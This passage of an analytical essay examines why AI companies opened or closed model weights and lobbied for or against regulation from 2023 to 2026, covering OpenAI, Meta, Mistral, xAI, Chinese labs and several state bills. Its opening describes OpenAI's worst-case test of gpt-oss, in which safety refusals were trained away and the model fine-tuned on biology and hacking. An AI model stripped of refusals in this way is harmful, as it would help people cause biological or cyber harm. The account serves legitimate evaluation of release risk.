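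They first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They compared these versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the biology version beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model that could also browse the web. The hacking version did not match o3 either. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk threshold, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025),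 OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach that threshold.

The second question was whether gpt-oss would add much to the models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They did not give the rival models the same malicious training, so they probably overestimated the fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data in the model's original training as a safeguard, but this achieved little, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in this way.

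These tests are much better evidence than a general statement that open models are good for the world. OpenAI could have found that the model was too dangerous, and it published the methods and results in enough detail for others to criticise them. Three outside groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. But OpenAI chose the threshold and made the final decision. In later years, attackers will also be able to use better training methods on the same weights.

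The comparison with other open models also makes it hard to separate the commercial explanation from the safety one, because DeepSeek's release both made secrecy less valuable to OpenAI and reduced the extra harm that an OpenAI release could do. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2019, when larger rival models appeared before OpenAI published the full GPT-2. The fixed threshold matters more because open models can become very dangerous without any single release looking reckless if each developer only asks whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one released. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so by its own standard it had a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep its strongest models closed.

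## Challengers that released their weights, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI led for most of the years it kept its weights closed, so its record can't show what a company does as it catches up. Several of its challengers began by releasing their weights. If laggards open their models and leaders close them, these companies should have stopped releasing weights as they approached the lead. Meta is the most useful case because it changed position more than once while Mark Zuckerberg remained in control.

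| Date | What Meta did | Capability rank | Revenue plans for AI | Safety reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers | Behind OpenAI | None; advertising paid for it | Limited access would prevent misuse |
| July 2023 | Made Llama 2 free for most businesses | Well behind GPT-4 | Mainly advertising | More people could find and fix flaws |
| July 2024 | Released Llama 3.1 and an essay praising openness | Close to the leaders | Mainly advertising | Outside scrutiny; large institutions could check attackers |
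| July 2025 | Promised care about what it would open | Behind again | Advertising, and devices such as smart glasses | "Novel safety concerns" about future models |
| April 2026 | Kept Muse Spark closed | In the top five | Its own apps; trial access for selected customers | None for closing it |
| August 2026 | Opened the small Muse Glimmer and published a second essay | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic | Free agents, paid computing, access for developers | Wide distribution would keep power balanced |
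| September 2026 | Left the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 undecided | Level with the leaders, by its own account | The same | None |
| October 2026 | Kept Muse Wonder closed and opened an older model | Near the top | Access and subscriptions; fees from large users of the open model | "Safety and capabilities" |

### Llama

When Meta released the first LLaMA, it said that a non-commercial research licence would help prevent misuse. Somebody leaked the weights about a week later. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, reported that Meta was making the next version, Llama 2, available for "research and commercial use". Zuckerberg argued that openness improved safety because more people could look for problems. Five months earlier, Meta had cited safety as a reason to limit access, though the leak had since shown it that its limits didn't work. Meta still held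 back one size of Llama 2 because it had not had time to test it properly for abuse.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Meta's own tests, and no other open model was as strong. Catching up did not lead Meta to withhold the weights, and Zuckerberg openly gave business reasons for releasing them in an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company's platform again. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Almost all of Meta's money came from advertising, though documents from a copyright lawsuit later revealed that it also took a share of what some cloud companies earned by hosting Llama.

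He made two safety arguments besides outside scrutiny. He thought that large institutions, with more computing power, could use open models to stop smaller attackers. He also doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, since the weights fit on a thumb drive and spies could steal them. That second argument doesn't apply to ordinary criminals, who would find it much harder to steal weights than to download them. In a podcast interview that April, however, he had said Meta would stop opening its models if their capabilities changed qualitatively and release seemed irresponsible.

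### The 2025 memo

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and a Meta executive denied claims that the company had trained it on test questions (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg then started a new lab under Alexandr Wang, whom he hired from the data company Scale AI in a $14.3 billion deal. Meta offered some engineers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*.

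On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set out his plans in a short Meta memo, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have an AI that was more capable than any human and would help them pursue their own goals. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

On Meta's earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg gave investors a second reason. He said that his thinking had not changed much and that Meta would keep sharing leading open models, but that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run. He wondered whether releasing those was "primarily helping competitors", a concern that isn't in the memo.

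Meta was further behind than it had been a year earlier, so the simple rule would have predicted more enthusiasm for openness. The safety concern was about future models, since nobody thought Llama 4 was too dangerous to release. I am wary of the explanation that Meta was already behaving like the leader it was spending money to become, because nearly every laggard hopes to lead, and an analyst who treats that hope as market position can explain anything. The remark on the earnings call is better evidence of a commercial motive.

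### Muse Spark, Glimmer and Wonder

The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept its weights closed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* placed it just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on an index of benchmarks. People could use it in Meta's app, and selected customers could try building on it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). The same day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

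Meta's announcement gave no reason for withholding the weights, but the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* contains a good one. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological capabilities. Some of those safeguards run on Meta's servers, outside the model, so a downloaded copy would lack them. Meta judged the model safe "given its deployment context". These circumstances come close to the condition Zuckerberg set in 2024 for no longer releasing models openly.

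In July Meta released version 1.1 and undercut its rivals. Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories had "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* pointed out that Meta could subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on access fees cannot do.

Then on 10 August Zuckerberg published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models". Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, that day. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from its larger Muse model and gave it a standard open source licence. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta also planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time.

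Zuckerberg argued in the essay that safety depends on a balance of power. In his view, one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, defenders would use theirs to repair the world's software. He therefore thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

The argument is weaker for biology, where he wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve cures faster. He said society should adjust its strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but by then it would be too late to withdraw an open model.

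The essay also contains a commercial reason to keep the newest model closed. Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies copy innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". Three weeks later, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Wang called the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every current Chinese model.

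On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder for developers through its programming interface, with a stronger version for subscribers to its coding product (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Lambert judged that only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was ahead on traditional benchmarks (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). Three days after the launch, when it already had two stronger models out, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this as the model promised in August.

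Wang now said "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing "both safety and capabilities". "Capabilities" could refer to how the models might be misused or to their value to Meta.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observed that Zuckerberg had said close to the opposite five weeks earlier, when he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements conflict less than this suggests, because a company can release a model for people to use without letting them download it, and anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder. Still, few readers of the August essay would have expected Meta to keep its best model closed.

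Muse Spark Open also makes it harder to explain the April decision by safety alone, because it is a later version of the model that had probably reached "high risk" before safeguards. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and states that the model met the company's thresholds for release, with a full evaluation report to follow. OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by retraining gpt-oss, but Meta's announcement does not mention a similar test. Meta may have reasoned, as OpenAI did, that the added risk was small because strong open models were already available, but the announcement does not make that argument.

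### Rank, revenue or China

Capability rank is consistent with Meta's decision to open its models in 2023, when it was behind, and with the closed releases of 2026. It does not explain why Meta stayed open in July 2024, when it had nearly caught up, or why it became more cautious in July 2025, when it had fallen behind again.

A developer's source of revenue is a better predictor than its market rank. In July 2024 and again in October 2026, Meta had a model close to the best in the world and stronger than any open rival. It released the weights of the 2024 model, when it sold almost no access to its models. It kept the 2026 model closed, when it was selling access and subscriptions. Meta's rank was similar on both dates, so rank can't explain the difference. Safety might, since the 2026 model is far more capable. Advertising was still Meta's main business in 2026, so a new and much smaller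 source of revenue may have been enough to change what it did with its best model.

Meta's turn back towards openness in August 2026 is harder to explain by revenue than by competition from China, because Meta had just started to court paying developers. Zuckerberg wrote that America and its allies should lead in open models, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as the leaders Meta was trying to match. Lambert estimated that without the October releases by Meta and the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He ranked Meta's Muse Spark Open below Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Meta therefore gave up few sales by opening it, because customers could already download better models.

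But Zuckerberg had promised open Muse models in April, three months before Kimi K3 appeared. And Chinese open models were already strong in July 2025, when he moved away from open releases. None of the three explanations accounts for that memo well.

European law is a less likely cause. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, links Meta's strategy to this exemption. Muse Glimmer's licence may well qualify, but Muse Spark Open's probably does not, since Lambert reports that it comes with an acceptable-use policy and requires companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement. The exemption also does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

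Meta's public position on what governments should do changed less than its own release practices. In August 2026 Zuckerberg still called it a mistake to restrict open models, including foreign ones. This is what the revenue theory predicts for a company that earns most of its money from a product that uses models.

### Mistral

Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the company began with openness as its main selling point. That September it released its first model by posting only a download link, under a licence that allowed any use. In February 2024 it launched its flagship model, Mistral Large, which customers could use only as a service. Mistral said that only GPT-4 ranked higher among models sold this way. It announced at the same time that Microsoft would distribute the model and invest about €15 million.

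Mistral closed its best model when it claimed second place, as one would expect of a company that sells access to its models and is catching up with the leaders. It did not stay in second place, and its later flagships became more open again. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research in July 2024 but charged for commercial use. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then released Mistral Large 3 that December for any use. When it announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, Kitson described the company as a challenger to Chinese dominance in open weights, although Lambert noted on 17 October that the weights were not yet out.

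Market position explains this sequence better than it explains Meta's. Part of Mistral's business also depends on European companies and governments that want to run models on their own computers, so Mistral, unlike OpenAI, has this reason to favor open weights.

### xAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, alleging among other things that it had abandoned its promise of openness and kept GPT-4 secret for Microsoft's benefit. At the time, his own company, xAI, offered its Grok chatbot to paying subscribers and had not released the weights. Musk announced on 11 March that xAI would release them, and it published Grok-1 six days later under a standard open source licence. This was the base model, without the extra training used to make a chatbot, and it was much less capable than GPT-4. Later that month, xAI announced an improved version, Grok-1.5, but did not release its weights.

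The timing suggests that the lawsuit prompted the release, since Musk's complaint about secrecy would look more credible if his own company had an open model. In early 2025 Musk described a general policy of releasing each version's weights once the next version was fully ready. xAI released the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025, a year after launching it and six months after launching its successor. The licence barred people from using the model to train others. Musk said then that Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months, which would have been a year after that model's launch.

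By mid-2025 xAI's best model was near the top of several benchmarks, and xAI kept its weights closed. This policy resembled the one Wang announced for Meta in 2026, except that Musk was also accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding promise of openness. His accusation could still be right, but xAI's conduct adds no support for it.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek is the clearest exception to the simple rule. After R1 nearly caught up with OpenAI, DeepSeek kept publishing the weights of its main models for the rest of 2025. It also sells access at low prices, but it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and had little need for the revenue. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field. He thought a company's lasting strength was its staff, and that talented engineers like to see others build on their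 work. OpenAI's founders had reasoned about recruitment in much the same way in 2015.

Moonshot moved from closed to open, the reverse of OpenAI. It launched its Kimi chatbot in 2023 as a closed product, then released the weights of its first flagship model, Kimi K2, in July 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had drawn attention away from Moonshot. This is the behavior expected of a developer that has fallen behind. But Moonshot also released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it had nearly caught up with the American leaders and had more to lose.

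Alibaba has been more selective, releasing a very large number of open Qwen models but keeping some of its strongest closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, and selling access to them through its cloud. In October 2026 its chairman told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence, according to Constantin. This argument suited Alibaba's business because the company rents out computers to run open models, and a listener could easily have missed that it had not always opened its best models.

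DeepSeek and Moonshot kept releasing their leading weights after they had nearly caught up, as Meta did in 2024. Meta in 2026, xAI and, for a time, Mistral did not. The Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release weights that their American rivals lack. Many foreign customers would hesitate to send their data to a service in China but will run a Chinese model on their own machines. A company short of advanced chips can also reach more users if others supply the computing power. Lambert describes licences that let some open-weight developers claim a share of the revenue when large companies resell their models.

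## Who asked for AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a company's decision to release or withhold weights, a law it asks for would also limit its competitors. Economic theory predicts that the leading sellers of access will favour laws that require testing and reporting. In 2023 OpenAI, then the market leader, asked Congress for such a law.

### Altman in Washington and Brussels

Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted developers to test such models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, when Senator Lindsey Graham asked him about creating an agency to oversee AI, Altman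 said "We'd be enthusiastic about that" and agreed that it should be able to take a licence away. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, doubted that the country needed a new agency.

A licence is a barrier to entry in Stigler's sense, but Altman did try to limit its reach. GeekWire reported that he said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, though "we still need them to comply with things". These limits only partly answer the suspicion that his motive was commercial. A capability threshold exempts a small company until its model is good enough to compete with the leader's, which is when the leader would most want protection. The model also starts to become dangerous at that point, so a sincere regulator might choose the same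 threshold.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the Senate subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, as Altman did.

In Brussels, OpenAI had been asking for less regulation. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a seven-page paper that the company had sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act. The draft law imposed strict duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that amendment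 and gave makers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for less regulation, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper, and that both the law and the technology had changed a great deal since. The two positions are compatible, because GPT-3 would probably have fallen below any threshold Altman had in mind for licences. But his company was opposing an imminent burden, while the one he asked for did not yet exist. A week or so after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and he soon withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected to proposals to make them the legal minimum.

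### The accusation of 2023

That autumn Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, accused the industry of spreading fear for profit. He said some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were encouraging people to worry about human extinction. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) describes the argument that followed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng. In a post quoted by Futurism, he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

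Hassabis denied this in a CNBC interview, carried in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. His denial is weak evidence, since an executive who wanted regulatory capture would deny it too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a better answer when he pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies had invented it.

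Hinton's reply addresses Ng's accusation about motives, but LeCun had made a different point to him. LeCun wrote that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open models. In Bruce Yandle's terms, they were Baptists, who support regulation for moral reasons, and their warnings, however sincere, were useful to bootleggers, who profit from it.

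The accusation also fits some companies better than others. Warnings of extinction came mainly from the heads of specialised laboratories. The heads of the largest technology companies seldom spoke of it, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed the idea in 2023 even though his company had invested heavily in OpenAI. The accusers also had interests of their own. LeCun's employer had released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI start-ups, many of which benefit from free models. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders were calling for rules while lobbying hard to shape them in their own favour, and that they disagreed on what the rules should be.

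### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It proposed specific duties, so companies had to say whether they would accept them, which is harder than supporting regulation in general. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to test whether their models could help cause mass casualties or a very damaging cyberattack, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. Fortune (2024) reported that the July text also required yearly audits and a certificate of compliance signed under penalty of perjury.

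In August, legislators narrowed the state's power to act before harm had occurred and removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The costs in the table's last column are estimates based on the bill's provisions and each company's business.

| Company or person | Position, August 2024 | Stated reason | What the bill would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | National security is a federal matter, and a state law would drive talent out of California | Audits, some liability, and legal force for safety promises it had already made |
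| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Serious misuse might be only one to three years away | Much the same as for OpenAI |
| Google | Opposed | California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI | The same, plus identity checks on some customers of its cloud |
| Meta | Opposed | The bill would deter innovation and the release of open models | Possible liability for what others did with copies of its models |
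| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported | AI is a potential risk to the public, like other products that governments regulate | The same duties as OpenAI's, but for a younger company with less revenue |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed | The costs would fall on start-ups and favour closed models | Nothing directly, but lower returns if its start-ups suffered |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most informative pair to compare. Both sold access to leading closed models and already had written policies for managing catastrophic risks, so the bill would have cost them about the same. But they took opposite positions on it in letters dated 21 August. Neither revenue source nor relative compliance cost can explain that difference.

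In its letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of SB 1047 but wanted Congress to act instead, and it did not mention any burden on itself. Senator Wiener's office complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the letter did not criticise any provision. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state officials responsibility for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But the bill was much milder than what Altman had requested 15 months earlier. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the bare minimum and noted that it had no licensing regime. Two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's opposition, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

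When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he called for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which suggests that OpenAI objected to more than state laws. Fortune (2025) described the testimony as worlds away from his first. OpenAI's models had become far more capable in those two years, so a growing fear of danger would predict a call for stricter rules. But OpenAI's lead had shrunk, and a company with rivals close behind loses more from a delay. The new administration was also hostile to regulation, which may have made a request for licences look pointless.

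Anthropic (2024) agreed that the federal government might handle these risks best, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", that companies like itself could feasibly meet the burden, and that the thresholds would largely exempt smaller ones. It also said that it invested heavily in safety and wanted the law to encourage the same attitude across the industry. A company would say this whether it wanted to raise its rivals' costs or worried that they were careless.

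Anthropic's lobbying in July is more revealing. The company offered to support the bill only if legislators weakened it, among other things by abolishing the Frontier Model Division, and they accepted many of its amendments. These changes lowered costs for every developer, including Anthropic's rivals. Asking for them makes sense if Anthropic wanted to limit its own burden, but little sense if it wanted to use the bill to hurt competitors.

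Meta had more to lose than the others because it could not control copies of Llama once people had downloaded them. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in June that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains why critics thought the liability might end open-weight releases, and why this would hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own models.

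The most detailed objections came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Writing on 2 August, before the last amendments, it argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups must hire expensive outside counsel. Fixed costs like these usually weigh more on small companies. It also warned, reasonably, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. Legislators later excluded developers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

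Other parts of the letter were weaker. The firm said that start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors. It also claimed that Google's Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, none of which came from a small company, already exceeded one of the bill's computing thresholds. That threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model, but the firm counted the power used to train these models from scratch.

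Musk is the clearest exception to the theory. xAI was well behind the leaders and planned to train models large enough for the bill to cover, so it had good reason to oppose new fixed costs. In the post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, Musk called his support for the bill "a tough call" and said that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. He had certainly done so long before he had an AI company to protect. He was also suing OpenAI, and slowing the leader might have helped xAI catch up, but this law would have slowed xAI too.

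Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody ever bore these costs.

### SB 53 and the two Massachusetts bills

Wiener returned in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The bill dropped the audits and most of the liability. The new law mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. In 2026 Massachusetts legislators considered two versions of a similar law, which Axios compared. Anthropic endorsed one, and OpenAI endorsed the other some weeks later, in July.

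| Bill | Main duties | Position of the two companies | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Publish safety protocols | Anthropic supported it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead. | Little, since both already published such documents |
| Massachusetts, stricter version, 2026 | Independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports; the attorney general could sue and seek penalties | Anthropic supported it | Repeated testing, bad publicity after a poor result, and possible lawsuits |
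| Massachusetts, weaker version, 2026 | No such tests, reports or penalties | OpenAI supported it | Much less |

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity, because the law required little that the company wasn't already doing. Its support for the stricter Massachusetts bill is stronger evidence, because the bill would have required Anthropic to submit its models to outside testers twice a year and publish the results. The company could have backed the weaker version and still said it favoured regulation. The tests would have cost a smaller developer more in proportion to its revenue, so commercial advantage could also explain the choice. But OpenAI could have gained the same advantage and did not want it.

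### The capture charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

A week later Anthropic published a reply that did not name Sacks, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei said that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. The law still places lighter duties on smaller companies that train the most powerful models. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company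 that refused to sell to Chinese-controlled businesses, and that this cost it a lot of revenue.

The exemption is Amodei's best point, because Anthropic had asked the state to spare newcomers the fixed costs that might keep them out of the market. His point about customers is less convincing because it covers only start-ups that build products on Claude, Anthropic's model. Start-ups that train competing models or host open ones take revenue away from Anthropic. Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies cost Anthropic revenue, but it also made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers. In the same statement, Amodei opposed selling advanced American chips to China. That would raise his rivals' costs, though many people with no commercial stake favour such controls on security grounds.

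LeCun repeated his accusation the following month, after Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and a US senator responded by calling for tougher rules. He accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into restricting open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. But Anthropic's report concerned the misuse of its own closed model. It advertised Claude's capabilities but also weakened the claim that developers who host their models can prevent misuse.

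Both sides funded political groups. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums show that the donors care about the outcome, but they don't show why, since a company would pay to support a law that protected the public or one that protected its revenue.

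Anthropic also changed its commitments that February. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training stronger models if it could not make them safe enough. Its new policy no longer promised to pause if competitors continued. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

This decision fits commercial interest very well, because a company that pauses alone loses customers and rank. It also fits sincere concern, since someone who fears a race would want a law that binds everyone. But the promise had helped Anthropic's reputation for more than two years, and the company withdrew it before keeping it had caused any visible loss. This is a reason to give less credit to any voluntary commitment that Anthropic can revoke when it becomes a burden.

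Events in summer 2026 point the other way. In April Anthropic had limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) credits the "Mythos scare" with ending the Trump administration's hands-off approach. In June the government effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, including the newly launched Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic objected. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) observes that the company had in effect used the open-weights camp's argument to defend itself.

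If Anthropic's warnings were a strategy to burden its rivals, the strategy failed badly, because the government acted first against Anthropic. That failure does not rule out a selfish motive. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence of its motives, because it kept asking for the government to have such powers after learning that officials might use them against it.

### Calls to slow down

By July 2026 executives who had opposed state regulation were proposing national bodies. Hassabis, whose parent company had fought SB 1047, called for an AI standards organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate one another under government supervision. He told Axios that he had briefed the administration and the heads of rival laboratories, who broadly agreed, and that he wanted it to start work before the end of the year. Such a body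 could draw on the companies' technical knowledge but would also give them considerable influence over their own rules.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

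The letter's signatories worked for competing companies, so the market position of any one company can't explain why they all asked for the same thing. They did have some interests in common. Many own shares in established developers, which might gain if progress slowed and newcomers found it harder to catch up, and AI that builds AI could replace them at work. But slower progress might just as easily reduce the value of their shares, and most of them had no need to take a public position. The letter makes it more likely that concern about automated development inside these companies is sincere, whatever their executives' motives are.

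Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In November he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

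The waiting period would preserve a leader's position against American rivals but could let a foreign developer overtake it. Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model on 1 January and an American rival matches it on 1 March. If each waits 75 days, Anthropic can start using its model for research in the middle of March and the rival in the middle of May, so Anthropic keeps its two-month lead. If a Chinese developer not bound by American law also matched the model on 1 March, it could start immediately, about two weeks before Anthropic. If Zuckerberg was right about the value of a two-month lead, a leader that volunteers for this rule is taking a large risk, unless it expects China to accept a similar one.

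Anthropic's request for a legal power to block training also fits both explanations. It is a strange request from a company that had lost two products to government intervention five months earlier, but a law with known procedures might be safer for Anthropic than officials acting without such a law.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). By then the accusation applied to four competing companies, which makes it less plausible as a claim about Anthropic's advantage over the other three. But all four would benefit from protection against newcomers. The exemptions and thresholds in the final text would show how much of the burden fell on newcomers.

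Critics on the other side thought Anthropic was doing too little. On 18 November the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its February decision on pausing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* noted that the company was about to sell shares to the public, a time when a reputation for safety is especially valuable. The organisers are not entirely disinterested either, since the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI.

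Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, while the statement accused it of adding to a danger it had described correctly. The second accusation is easier to check because it concerns what Anthropic does. The company sells the technology it warns about and has dropped its promise to stop even if others continue. It may sincerely believe that a careful developer at the front is safer than a careless one, but that belief also justifies everything its investors would want it to do. The laws it keeps requesting are an exception, because its investors would not want them.

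## The open-weights letter of July 2026

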